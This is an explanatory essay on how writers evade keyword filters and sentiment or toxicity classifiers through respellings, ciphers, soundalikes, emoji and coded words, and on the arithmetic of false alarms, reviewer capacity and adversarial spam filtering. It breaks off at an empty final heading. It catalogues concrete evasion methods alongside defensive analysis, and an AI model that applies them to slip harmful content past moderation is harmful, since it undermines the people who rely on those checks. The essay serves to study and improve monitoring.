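# Coded words and text classifiers: how people evade keyword filters and sentiment analysis, and what it costs those who monitor

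## Filters, sentiment classifiers and what evasion means

A forum filter that blocks the word "idiot" will stop the comment "The referee is an idiot" but allow "The referee is an 1diot", though readers understand both as the same insult. The filter compares characters, so it doesn't match the digit 1 to the letter i. "The referee has nothing between the ears" also gets through because it conveys the insult in ordinary spelling without using the blocked word.

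Keyword filters and text classifiers screen much of what people write, including captions, emails, schoolwork and chat in online games. A keyword filter flags or blocks text that contains a string on a list. A sentiment classifier labels the attitude of a text as positive, negative or neutral, and a toxicity classifier scores how likely readers are to find a text abusive. People who know or suspect that a program is screening their text often change the words but keep the meaning. They may respell a word or use a coded term, which is an expression that stands for another one and that the intended readers understand. Whoever runs the program then has to decide how much harmless text they are willing to flag in order to catch the changed words.

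### Matching strings

The simplest keyword filter searches a text for each entry on its list and reports a match wherever the same characters appear in sequence, even inside a longer word. In April 1996 the profanity filter at AOL, an American internet provider, stopped people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscenity. Programmers still call this the Scunthorpe problem. When a filter replaces words instead of blocking them, the error is visible in the text. Replacing "ass" with "butt" everywhere, for example, turns "classic" into "clbuttic".

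Matching only whole words would stop filters from blocking "Scunthorpe" and "classic", but they would still block listed words used innocently. In 2003 members of the British House of Commons found that a new spam filter was blocking emails about the Sexual Offences Bill, which they were debating. Three years later a man in Manchester could not get his complaint about a planning application through to the council because he had called a structure an "erection". In both cases the filters correctly matched listed words but could not take the surrounding sentence into account.

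Craig Cockburn ran into the Scunthorpe problem twice. In 2004 Hotmail refused his surname because of its first four letters, and his job title caused problems with his work email because "specialist" contains "Cialis", a drug often advertised in spam. Hotmail first advised him to spell his name C0ckburn, with a zero, a substitution that defeated its own filter.

Administrators answer such tricks with normalisation, which means converting altered spellings and lookalike characters to a standard form before checking them against the list. If a filter turns every 1 into an i and deletes spaces and punctuation, "1diot" and "i d i o t" match again, though "1oser" does not, because its 1 stands for an l. But each conversion also makes more harmless text resemble the listed words. Once a filter ignores spaces, "as suspected" contains "ass". In 2004 filters treated the name of the Horniman Museum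 in London as a version of "horny man" and held back some of its email. A free wireless service in Whakatāne, New Zealand, compared words by sound, and in 2008 it blocked searches for the town's name because "wh" in Māori is mostly pronounced as f. The town added its name to a list of exceptions, which is the usual remedy but only helps with harmless words that somebody has already noticed.

### Adding up a sentiment score

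Sentiment classifiers can also work from a list. In *VADER*, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) describe a free program they built for social media posts. They collected over 9,000 candidate words, emoticons and abbreviations and had ten people rate each from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept the roughly 7,500 that had a non-zero average and on which the raters did not disagree too widely. "Good" averaged 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5.

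Hutto, Klein and colleagues' *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader* shows how the program scores a sentence. The program looks up each word in a list and scores unlisted words as zero. A few grammar rules then adjust the scores of listed words. "Very" strengthens a word's score by 0.293, and a negation such as "not" multiplies it by −0.74. The program adds the results to get a sum *s*, then scales it to between −1 and 1 with the formula *s* / √(*s*² + 15). Under the customary cut-offs given in PyPI's *VADER-Sentiment-Analysis*, a score of 0.05 or more is positive, −0.05 or less is negative, and anything between is neutral.

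Take the review "Good food, horrible service."

- As written, *s* = 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6, and −0.6 / √(0.36 + 15) = −0.15. The label is negative.
- With "h0rrible", the program finds no entry for the word, so *s* = 1.9, and 1.9 / √(3.61 + 15) = 0.44. The label is positive.

The second result is clearly positive, matching the score that the documentation gives for "The book was good." Changing one character made the program score a complaint as praise. Adding "very" does not help, because the program applies it only to words on its list, so "very h0rrible" adds nothing to the score.

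A word list can include a respelling once it becomes common. VADER's list has both "sux" and "sucks", each scored at −1.5. But adding a respelling takes more effort than inventing one, since VADER's method requires ten human raters for each new entry. The list works well on writers who have no reason to evade it. On a set of tweets, Hutto and Gilbert found that VADER's scores correlated with the average of 20 human raters at 0.881, compared with 0.888 for an individual rater. There is no reason to expect the same correlation for writers who know about the list.

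### Tokens, scores and thresholds

A trained classifier learns from examples instead of using a hand-made list of word scores. Its makers collect texts that people have already labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal weights until its output matches those labels as closely as possible. To score a new text, the classifier splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts the tokens into numbers and combines them using the weights to produce a score, usually between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, and the program flags any text that scores above it.

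In an invented example, a very simple toxicity classifier starts every text at −1, adds 3 for the token "idiot" and adds nothing for the other words in the sentence about the referee. The total is 2, which the standard formula 1 / (1 + e^−x) converts to a score of 0.88. With a threshold of 0.7, the program flags the comment. "1diot" is not in the vocabulary, so the classifier splits it into fragments such as "1", "dio" and "t", which appeared in many harmless texts during training. If the fragments add 0.4 altogether, the total is −0.6, the score is 0.35, and the comment passes. The operator could catch it by lowering the threshold to 0.3, but the program would then also flag every harmless text that scores between 0.3 and 0.7.

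Real classifiers can also use context. Many build on BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, which interprets each token using the words on both sides. The rest of a sentence can therefore reveal a disguised word, but it doesn't always. *Lost in Translation* (2025), an article from the security firm SpecterOps, describes a respelled review that an average reader would still take as negative but the model labels positive, because the altered tokens no longer carry the right values. One review is not enough to tell how often this works. Hutto and Gilbert had already pointed out the general weakness, which is that trained methods depend on training sets that contain the features that matter, and the sets for short social media posts often lack them.

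### From flag to action

Automatic screening commonly puts flagged text in a queue for human reviewers, and some of what they find leads to action. A platform may delete the post, show it to fewer people or suspend the account. A state censor may have the text removed, and police who search posts for threats may send an officer to the person's home. A school that runs monitoring software on pupils' accounts may ring the parents.

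Some operators use filters without human reviewers. A chat filter in a game, for example, blanks a word immediately, and any mistake affects the player. Where alerts go into a queue for review, a mistake also wastes a reviewer's time. Reviewers have a fixed review capacity, the number of alerts they can examine in a given period. When alerts exceed that capacity, the system is in overload, and real cases wait or go unseen. Operators tolerate such crude programs because they have so much material to check. TikTok reported removing 150 million videos between July and September 2024, of which its automated systems had flagged 120 million.

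The vocabulary for judging such a system comes from four counts. Suppose a program screens 1,000 messages, 50 of which are of the kind sought:

| | Of the kind sought | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 60 harmless messages that the program flags are false positives, or false alarms. The 10 target messages that it misses are false negatives. Recall is the share of target messages that the program flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are targets, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. The base rate is the share of all messages that are targets, here 5%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a program that never flagged anything would get 95% of messages right, while this one gets 93%.

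If half of the 40 writers whom the program catches learn a respelling, it flags 20 real cases and the same 60 harmless messages as before. Recall drops to 40% and precision to 25%, although neither the program nor the harmless messages have changed. To catch the missing 20 again, the operator has to loosen the matching or lower the threshold, which also flags more harmless messages. How fast their number grows relative to the real cases depends heavily on the base rate, which is far below 5% for rare targets.

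### From Aesop to algospeak

Writers were evading censors long before software filtered text. According to Loseff's *On the Beneficence of Censorship* (1984), the Russian satirist Mikhail Saltykov-Shchedrin is usually credited with bringing the term "Aesopian language" into use in the 1860s. It means writing that communicates with the reader while concealing forbidden content from the censor. The Conversation's *What is algospeak* (2023) gives the example of "the big job", which could stand for revolution under the tsars.

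Human censors made the same two errors as filters, passing coded texts and blocking harmless ones. Loseff, who had written in Aesopian language himself before he left the Soviet Union, prefaces his book with a scene from Gogol's story "The Nose". A clerk suspects that a customer's odd notice is libelous, because the week before he accepted one about a runaway black poodle, and the poodle turned out to mean the treasurer of some institution. Loseff also imagines an ideal Censor, who strikes out an anti-government line even when it belongs to a character in a novel and has no bearing on the real government. This error is similar to that of a spam filter that blocks emails about the Sexual Offences Bill.

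Leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits and symbols ("1337" for "leet", from "elite"), developed on the computer bulletin boards of the 1980s. One theory is that users created it to get around filters that operators had set up to block talk of hacking. Spammers later used the same kind of respelling in bulk email, where "V1agra" became common. The word "algospeak" dates from about 2021 and covers the coded terms and respellings that people use to avoid automated moderation, real or imagined, such as "seggs" for sex and "leg booty" for LGBTQ. *Among the New Words* (2024), in the journal *American Speech*, describes users who avoid words they assume are banned, and related topics as well, just in case. Some coded language may therefore be a response to rules that don't exist.

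How a coded term affects a monitoring system depends largely on whom the writer wants to exclude. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, argue that algospeak is meant to exclude machines while reaching as many people as possible. They treat moderation software as a bystander to a human conversation, and expect that the more a writer alters a text, the harder it is to detect and the fewer people understand it. If they are right, human reviewers will understand most algospeak that reaches the review queue.

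Older secret languages were meant to keep other people from understanding. Gay men in early twentieth-century Britain used Polari among themselves when public hostility was strong. In rhyming slang, "telephone" became "dog and bone" and then just "dog". According to The Conversation, this let one gang member ask another for a call with the police present. Flagging such a sentence achieves little if the reviewer doesn't know the slang either. Other coded language mainly marks membership of a group. Much leetspeak distinguished experienced users from newcomers, and a program that flags it for review produces a false alarm.

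In practice the aims overlap. In January 2023 the actress Julia Fox left an unsympathetic comment on a TikTok post, unaware that the name of a cosmetic in it stood for sexual assault, and she later apologised. Users had adopted the term to get past software, but it also misled a human reader. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) classifies coded expressions only by how the meaning is hidden and recovered, regardless of whether the writer's purpose was to evade moderation, be polite or signal to an in-group. That is a sensible way to build a detector, but it leaves the reviewer with the harder task of working out the purpose. A zero in place of an o can come from someone disguising a threat, or from a gamer whose first choice of username was already taken.

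## How writers hide a word

Firoozfar and colleagues sort coded expressions into 11 classes and 33 sub-classes, according to what the writer does to a word and what a reader must do to recover it. Whether a program can also recover the word matters a great deal to whoever runs the filter. A programmer can write a rule that turns every zero into an o, but no rule can derive "sex worker" from the letters of "accountant", which has had that meaning on TikTok since about 2020.

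### Altered spelling and sound

Changed spelling is usually the easiest disguise to reverse. During the 2022 protests in Iran, The Conversation reports, people wrote "Ir@n", and a reader only has to notice that @ looks like an a. The respelling defeats string matching, but normalisation undoes it by changing the @ back to an a. A masked letter, as in "dr*g", is harder for a program to reverse because the asterisk could stand for any letter. The pattern fits "drag" and "dreg" as well as "drug". Readers work out which word is meant from the rest of the sentence, which a keyword filter does not use.

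Writers can avoid symbols altogether by respelling a word by its sound. "Seggs" contains only ordinary letters, so normalisation has nothing to convert, and the reader has to hear the word to recognise it. A filter can compare words by sound, but it will then make errors like the one in Whakatāne. Comparing sounds also fails on "le dollar bean", which means "lesbian". According to *Among the New Words*, the phrase comes from the respelling "le$bian", which text-to-speech software read out with the word "dollar" in the middle. Someone who has never seen the earlier spelling will struggle to work it out from the sound.

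### Shortened words and ciphers

Shortening a word removes most of the letters that a filter could match. For example, domestic violence becomes "DV", and a filter that searches for "DV" will also flag people discussing digital video, even if it matches only whole words. Readers understand which meaning is intended because they know the abbreviation and can tell what the conversation is about.

Ciphers replace the word according to a fixed rule. In "161", each digit gives a letter's place in the alphabet, so the number spells AFA, for Anti-Fascist Action. The reader has to suspect that there is a rule and know what it is. ROT13, an old internet cipher, moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and repeating the move restores the original. A list of plain words catches neither cipher, but a program can apply the reverse rule to everything it screens. This seldom causes false alarms with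 long words, because few of them turn into other words, though ROT13 does turn "purely" into "Cheryl". Numbers cause more false alarms, since a program that converts every 161 into AFA will also flag house numbers and bus routes.

### Ordinary words with a second meaning

In July 2020 a TikTok user posted a song about telling people he was an accountant because nobody asks accountants questions. People who make adult content took up the phrase, which gave "accountant" a second meaning. The word is spelled correctly and its usual meaning is harmless, so normalisation has nothing to correct. A trained classifier doesn't do much better if its training examples of the word came from texts about tax returns. Only the context can reveal the second meaning, and "I'm an accountant" provides very little context.

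An operator can list the word anyway and accept the false alarms. *Creative Language Encoding under Censorship* (Ji and Knight, 2018) describes Chinese censors doing this after a rainstorm killed 77 people in Beijing in July 2012, partly because the government was slow to respond. The censors added general terms such as "accident" to their blacklist and removed posts about accidents of every kind. Listing the Chinese word for "brother-in-law" would cause the same problem. Some writers use it for the Russian politician Dmitry Medvedev because it sounds like the end of his name in Chinese, but the filter would also catch everyone who mentions a brother-in-law.

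Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, looked for Chinese reviews on Google Maps that hide a complaint inside positive or neutral wording. They compiled a dictionary of 100 coded phrases, searched about 118,000 reviews for them, checked the matches by hand, added any new codes to the dictionary and repeated the search until they found no more. They labelled about 2,350 reviews, not counting a pilot sample that they read in full. Although they were specialists using a list made for this purpose, only about 37% of those reviews contained a code. The dictionary didn't cause all the false matches, since the search also included reviews whose machine translations contained romanised Chinese.

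### New words and aliases

A newly built word causes less trouble once somebody has noticed it. "Covidiot" combines "Covid" and "idiot", and a reader who knows both words can work out what it means. A filter that matches only whole words misses it, although one that searches inside words will find "idiot" at the end. A trained classifier has to process it as fragments. But the operator can easily add the whole word to the list, because it has no innocent meaning.

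Some aliases for people and organisations are easy to reverse, while others are nearly impossible. *Stronger Together* (2025) gives "Leon Skum", an anagram of Elon Musk, as an example of "Voldemorting", which means avoiding a person's name as characters in Harry Potter avoid Voldemort's. A program could undo the anagram by sorting the letters. That wouldn't work for "the bald billionaire", meaning Jeff Bezos, because the reader has to know what Bezos looks like and how rich he is. A filter that lists names will miss both aliases.

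Chinese writers have used longer chains of association. According to *Be Appropriate and Funny* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2014), the politician Zhou Yongkang was called "Instant Noodles" because his name shares a character with Master Kang, a well-known noodle brand. Barack Obama became "Staring at the sea" after he received calligraphy with those words on a visit to China. Aliases like these, based on a person's reputation or an event in their life, made up 26% of the 548 that Zhang and colleagues sorted. They wrote a program to imitate the seven other methods they had identified but left this one out, because the program would have had to track every event involving the people concerned. A filter needs much the same information to decode such aliases.

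### Descriptions, emoji and other languages

Some writers replace the word with another expression. English speakers understand "passed away" for "died", and it gets past a list that contains only the blunt word. If the operator listed the phrase too, the filter would flag many condolences. Figures of speech require a little more knowledge. *Among the New Words* records "grippy sock hotel" for a psychiatric hospital, which readers understand if they know that such hospitals give patients non-slip socks. Each of the three words is harmless, so a program that adds up word scores finds nothing. An operator could list the whole phrase with little risk of false alarms, but writers can use many other descriptions.

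A filter that discards everything except letters also discards any message carried by emoji. The watermelon emoji stands for support for the Palestinians. The watermelon's use as a symbol goes back to 1967, when Israel banned displays of the Palestinian flag, and a reader has to know that history or at least the convention. A program can easily convert the emoji to the word "watermelon", but the word could also refer to the fruit. Other emoji work more like a cipher. Firoozfar and colleagues found writers using a left arrow to tell readers to read the letters beside it backwards. A programmer can add that rule in a few minutes, provided the filter keeps the arrow.

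Writers can evade a keyword list written for one language by switching to another. Translating the text before screening catches simple cases such as "muerte", the Spanish for "death", but it does not help with "newspaper eat", the phrase in the title of Wan and colleagues' paper. The Chinese for "not tasty" is *bu hao chi*. Said quickly, it sounds like *bao chi*, which can be written with characters that mean "newspaper eat". The reviewer then translated those characters into English. To recover the meaning, a reader has to translate the phrase back into Chinese and recognize what it sounds like.

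Of the 1,737 coded expressions in Firoozfar and colleagues' data, 257 (14.8%) combine two or more mechanisms. These are harder for a defender to handle than one would expect from the individual steps, because a program may have a rule for each step and still fail if it applies the rules in the wrong order.

### How researchers drew up the classes

After choosing a sorting principle, Firoozfar and colleagues took candidate classes from six earlier schemes and from linguistic theory, and tested them on 300 posts. The classes did not cover several cases, including ROT13 strings, the left arrow, and harmless phrases that share their initials with a forbidden one. They added classes for these, merged overlapping classes, and tested the result on another 300 held-back posts. They needed no new top-level class, so they stopped.

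That test is sensible but not demanding. If another way of hiding a word appeared in one post in 300, a random sample of 300 posts would still have more than a one-in-three chance of missing it.

Two trained annotators then labelled 2,000 English posts, 1,400 of them TikTok captions and the rest from Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter. They first decided whether a post contained coded language and marked the words, then assigned a class. Their agreement on whether a post was coded, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.852. Kappa is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed share of agreement and *c* is the share expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In the final labels, 44.8% of posts were coded. If each annotator marked about that share, they would agree by chance on about 51% of posts, and a kappa of 0.852 would mean they agreed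 on about 93%. Kappa was slightly higher for where the coded words began and ended (0.886) and slightly lower for the class (0.789).

Agreement between annotators suggests that people can apply the scheme consistently, but it does not prove that they were right, because two annotators who have never heard of a code will agree that a post using it is harmless. Annotators can also mistake an unfamiliar word for a code. Most disagreements between Wan and colleagues' two annotators were over dialect, and one candidate code word turned out to be a Beijing expression for pulling strings.

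The earlier schemes had narrower aims. Zhang and colleagues classified only Chinese substitutes for names, once by purpose and once by method. *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (Calhoun and Fawcett, 2023) is a linguistic study of TikTok. Its seven categories are based on the part of language that the writer manipulates, such as sound, word-building or spelling. It also describes gestures, which a program that screens only text cannot detect. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) goes further beyond text, with a preliminary taxonomy that covers speech and video as well as writing. Firoozfar and colleagues, by contrast, leave out images, audio and video.

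Fillies and Paschke (2024), in *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, sorted 69 terms from an earlier interview study into seven overlapping classes. These schemes can classify the same word quite differently. Fillies and Paschke class "unalive", used for "kill" or "dead", as a paraphrase, while Calhoun and Fawcett treat it as a new use of the prefix "un-".

The 2026 taxonomy covers more ground than any of these, and language models detect coded posts somewhat better when their instructions include it. But the smaller schemes are more useful to a defender in one respect. Fillies and Paschke separate respellings that produce a new string, such as "@b0rt!0n", from those that produce an existing word, such as "corn" for "porn". Wan and colleagues divide Chinese soundalikes in the same way. Firoozfar and colleagues don't divide their sound class this way, although the distinction matters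 to an operator, who can safely add "seggs" to a keyword filter but not "corn".

### What the counts mean

The catalogues can't show which of these methods writers use most, because each count depends on what its compilers looked for. Soundalikes account for about 65% of the class labels in Wan and colleagues' restaurant and local reviews, but sound-based substitutes make up only 13% of Zhang and colleagues' names and 21% of the coded expressions from TikTok and Bluesky.

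Firoozfar and colleagues gathered many of their posts by searching for known coded terms, so the 44.8% figure doesn't mean that nearly half of all posts are coded. Wan and colleagues offer a rare estimate from text that wasn't selected for its codes. In their pilot study, they read 5,391 Chinese-language reviews of American restaurants and found coded language in 19, or 0.35%, so anyone screening those reviews would have to find about one in 280. The true figure may be higher, since they could only count the codes they recognised, and the estimate is a poor guide to places where writers have more to fear.

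Catalogues are no better as evidence of success, because a term can thrive for years without ever fooling a filter. Fillies and Paschke assume that established algospeak terms exist only because they got past moderation, but *Among the New Words* describes people who disguise words even on sites that don't monitor text. Calhoun and Fawcett found that the habit had spread to posts at little risk of censorship, where people use it to be creative or to show which side they are on. Even among the Chinese name substitutes, Zhang and colleagues attributed only 6.56% purely to avoiding censorship, against 25.91% to humour or vividness. Another 25.32% had mixed purposes, which may have included avoiding censorship. Catalogues may also omit the most successful terms, since researchers may never notice a term that fools every filter.

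### How a code wears out

Zhang and colleagues explain that a coded name works because censors must decide quickly whether to block a post, and decoding a new alias takes longer. Once someone has decoded it, censors can add it to a codebook and look it up, so writers need a new one. Criticism of the Chinese president Xi Jinping has gone through several rounds of this, according to *Among the New Words*. Censors banned references to Winnie the Pooh, whom he supposedly resembles, and writers have also used "narrow-necked bottle", which sounds like his name in Chinese.

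A code has to spread to be useful, but the more it spreads, the sooner a censor hears of it. After the US Supreme Court ended federal protection of abortion in 2022, people on social media began to offer help with "camping", meaning travel to a state where abortion was legal. The term was soon in the news, and Kari Nixon of Whitworth University told NBC that a code is no longer a code if everybody is told what it is.

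Making codes more obscure helps writers only a little, because it also loses them readers. Fillies and colleagues define a point beyond which most of the audience can no longer follow most of the conversation, and a writer who wants to reach the public has to stay short of it. Zhang and colleagues showed 187 aliases from Chinese social media to nine native speakers who used it regularly and asked them to guess who was meant. The aliases scored 76% for being understood, and only 64 were understood by all nine readers. One reason for the failures was that some aliases were new. Every time a censor forces writers to change a code, then, the writers lose part of their audience until the new code catches on.

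People also use some coded words where there is no filter to avoid. "Unalive" goes back at least to a 2013 Spider-Man cartoon, and Scientific American notes that people now use it offline, so someone who writes it today may not be trying to hide anything.

Filter lists don't necessarily keep up with these changes. In 2021 a marketing company, FrontGate Media, offered a ready-made list of more than 700 words for people to block on their Facebook pages. An abandoned respelling on such a list does no harm because it no longer matches anything, but an ordinary word keeps producing alerts after writers stop using it as code. If a platform listed "accountant" and sex workers switched to another term, the filter would then flag only posts about actual accountants.

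## The arithmetic of false alarms and limited reviewers

Adding "accountant" to a keyword filter does little harm if reviewers have time to spare, but a lot if they are already behind. An operator can estimate the harm from review capacity, the base rate, recall, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts that the program flags.

### From base rate to precision

Suppose a program screens *N* messages and a share *b* of them are of the kind sought. That makes *Nb* targets, and a program with recall *r* flags *rNb* of them. The other *N*(1 − *b*) messages are harmless, and with a false positive rate of *f* the program flags *fN*(1 − *b*) of those. Dividing the real alerts by all the alerts gives the precision, and *N* cancels:

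precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which converts the chance that a target sets off an alert into the chance that an alert comes from a target. The two can differ greatly. The earlier program that screened 1,000 messages had a precision of 40% when one message in 20 was a target. If only one message in 100,000 were a target, the same 80% recall and 6.3% false positive rate would give a precision of about 0.013%, or one real alert in 7,900.

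People tend to overlook how rare a condition is when they hear that a test for it is accurate. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

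Axelsson studied software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which affects ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At that rate, lowering recall from 100% to 70% only reduces precision from 66% to 58%. Keeping recall at 100% but raising the false positive rate to one in 1,000 cuts precision to 2%. The false positive rate matters more because the formula multiplies it by a number close to 1, while it multiplies recall by the tiny *b*. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits what such a detector can do, and that several of the detectors then on record had rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few came close to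 the required rate. He acknowledged that his figures for the installation were guesses, but the conclusion holds for any target that is rare enough.

### A thousand reviews a day

In a hypothetical example, a service screens 10 million messages a day, 100 of which are the kind it is looking for. Its reviewers can read 1,000 alerts a day. They read the alerts in random order and recognise every target message they see. The operator can choose between three settings for the screening program.

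| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | Targets flagged | False alarms | Precision | Targets found in 1,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 1% | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% | 1 |
| Medium | 80% | 0.1% | 80 | 10,000 | 0.8% | 8 |
| Strict | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 1,000 | 5.7% | 57 |

The loose setting flags the most targets, but reviewers can read only one alert in 100, so they find about one target a day and the other 89 sit unread in the queue. The strict setting misses 40 targets, but reviewers find 57 because they can read almost everything it flags. When there are more alerts than reviewers can read, the number of targets found is review capacity times precision. Switching from loose to strict loses a third of the flagged targets but removes 99% of the false alarms.

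The figures are invented, but the result holds fairly generally. A ROC curve plots a detector's recall against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. According to Axelsson, the curve of a sensible detector has no dips, because an operator could beat any dip by switching at random between the settings on either side of it. On a curve without dips, raising the threshold never lowers precision, so an overloaded operator who reads alerts at random does no worse, and usually better, by tightening the filter until every alert can be read in the working day. Tightening it further only loses targets. A still stricter setting with 40% recall and a false positive rate of 0.001% would produce 140 alerts, and the reviewers would find only 40 targets, with time left to read more.

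With enough reviewers, the order reverses. If they could read every alert, the loose setting would find 90 targets, the medium one 80 and the strict one 60. But the service would need about 67,000 reviews a day, 67 times its capacity, for the loose setting to find as many targets as the strict one. Each extra target also adds more alerts as the setting loosens, about 450 when moving from strict to medium and about 9,000 when moving from medium to loose.

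An authority might pay that price if a single miss could kill many people, but it would have to hire the reviewers. If it loosens the filter and hires nobody, the chance that someone reads any given target falls from 57% to 0.9%, so the fear of a catastrophic miss does not by itself justify a longer queue. False alarms also do harm beyond the expense of review. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) points out that data of this kind come mostly from law-abiding people, whose privacy suffers when a system flags them by mistake.

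The order in which reviewers read alerts also matters. If the three settings are thresholds on one classifier, the strict setting's alerts are the highest-scoring ones in the loose queue. Reviewers who start with the highest scores will then find about 57 targets under any setting, or more if targets tend to score higher than false alarms among those top alerts.

The example is optimistic in treating reviewers as people who never tire and know every code. Axelsson judged from research on control rooms in power stations, mills and ships that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false, though nobody had yet run such experiments on computer intrusion detection. In the example, 94% of the alerts are false even on the strict setting. Axelsson also cites old security lore that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when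 the staff are used to false alarms.

### What evasion does to the queue

If half the writers the strict setting catches switch to a respelling, the program flags 30 targets and the same 1,000 harmless messages. The reviewers then find 29 targets a day instead of 57.

The authority can lower the threshold until recall is back at 60%. If that raises the false positive rate to 0.1%, the program flags 60 targets and 10,000 harmless messages, and the reviewers find six targets. The respelling cut the number of targets found by about half, and lowering the threshold then eliminated most of the rest. Anyone who looked only at recall would miss this loss, because recall counts every target flagged, including those the reviewers never reach.

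To break even, the operator would have to double recall while false alarms rose from 1,000 to no more than 2,000. On a curve without dips, breaking even is the best possible result, so an overloaded operator who reads at random gains nothing by lowering the threshold. The exception is when the disguised messages cluster at scores that few harmless messages share. The curve then has a dip, and the operator can flag just that range of scores. Otherwise the operator needs a way to separate the disguised messages from the harmless ones, such as a new rule, new training examples or a second check.

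### Listing spellings and listing words

The operator could add a rule that lists the disguised spellings of a word. If the word has six letters and each can appear in four forms (say the plain letter, a digit, a symbol and an accented version), there are 4⁶ = 4,096 ways to write it. If writers may also put a dot in any of the five gaps between letters, the number rises to 131,072. The operator has to list every spelling, because a writer can evade the filter with any that is missing.

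Normalisation does much better here. Each letter has three altered forms, so at most 18 conversions cover all 4,096 spellings, and one more rule deletes the dots. Each conversion still brings its usual false alarms. Writers also use far fewer spellings than they could, because readers have to recognise them, so an operator who lists the few popular ones will catch a good share.

In the strict setting after the evasion, the queue holds 30 targets and 1,000 false alarms. If ten of the hidden targets share one respelling that no harmless message contains, adding it to the keyword list raises the number of targets found from 29 to 38.

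Now suppose those ten writers instead use a common code word that appears in 2,000 messages a day. One entry catches all ten, with no need to list variants, but it also flags 1,990 innocent uses. The queue grows to 3,030 alerts and the reviewers find 13 targets, fewer than if the operator had not added the word. Once the writers switch to another word, the number of targets found drops to ten. Researchers have measured the same kind of burden from the soundalike words that Chinese writers use.

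A new entry therefore helps an overloaded operator only if its matches contain a higher share of targets than the existing queue. The common word in the example fails this test, because only 0.5% of its matches are targets, compared with 2.9% of the queue. An operator can estimate a word's share before adding it by reading a sample of its matches, though at a share as low as 0.5% the sample would need several hundred messages.

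### Evasion as a game

So far the writers have made one move and the operator has replied once. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game between two players, each choosing the best move against the other. The filter was naive Bayes, which weights each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate email, then adds up the weights.

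Each change to a message costs the spammer money, because a heavily altered advertisement sells less. The spammer does best to make the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, or no changes if even that set would cost more than the spammer gains from getting the message through.

The filter can then account for the spammer's changes. When a message looks innocent, the program works out which spam messages a spammer would have turned into exactly this text, and adds their probability to the probability that the message is spam. An innocent-looking text therefore gets a higher spam probability if it is the easiest disguise for a common kind of spam.

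Dalvi and colleagues tested an ordinary spam filter and one designed to counter evasion on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages when they were unaltered and 408 when a simulated spammer could replace up to 20 words with synonyms. In the same test, the second filter missed 164 and wrongly blocked one legitimate message, compared with two for the ordinary filter. When the spammer could add innocent words instead, the ordinary filter missed all 481 spam messages and the second filter missed 93.

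These are large improvements, but they depend on strong assumptions:

- Each player knows the other's costs and gains, and the spammer knows every weight in the filter.
- The spammer always makes the best move, and believes that the filter is still the ordinary one.
- Nobody has tampered with the messages on which the filter trained.

The test is also weak evidence about rare targets. Spam made up 16.6% of its messages, while targets made up only 0.001% in the example of 10 million messages a day. One false positive among 2,412 legitimate messages is a rate of 0.04%, or more than 4,000 false alarms a day in that example. Even no false positives among the 2,412 would be compatible with a true rate of about 0.12%, or 12,000 false alarms a day. A laboratory test meant to support monitoring for rare messages needs a far larger sample of harmless text.

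Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for several rounds in the version where spammers add words, and it never settled. Innocent words stopped being useful once spammers overused them, so the spammers dropped them, and the words then became useful again.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, rejected the assumption that the evader knows the filter and studied one who can only send test messages and see which get through. They proved that, when a filter adds up weights for the presence of words, such an evader can always find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of tests stays manageable as the vocabulary grows. The evader doesn't have to work out the whole filter, which can be computationally infeasible.

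In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much this matters in practice. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then added innocent words to spam. Random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them, but words that were common in ordinary English and rare in spam worked well. Without any access to the filters, the simulated spammer needed 112 of these words to get half the blocked spam past naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy. When the spammer could run more than 60,000 test messages through the filters, the numbers fell to 29 and 9.

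The only effective defence they found was frequent retraining. Once retrained on examples of the attack, both filters blocked about as much spam as before. They assumed and hoped that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. That is plausible for spam, since millions of recipients can report it. An authority that finds a few dozen real cases a day has far fewer examples to learn from, and none of a code that nobody has recognised.

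Lowd and Meek's filters were easier to evade when set to block 5% of legitimate email instead of 10%, because a higher threshold leaves the writer with less to change. The strict setting in the example would therefore probably lose recall faster than the loose one once writers started to react. Even so, its recall would have to fall from 60% to 8% before the reviewers found as few targets as they do with the medium setting and no evasion.

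### Crying wolf

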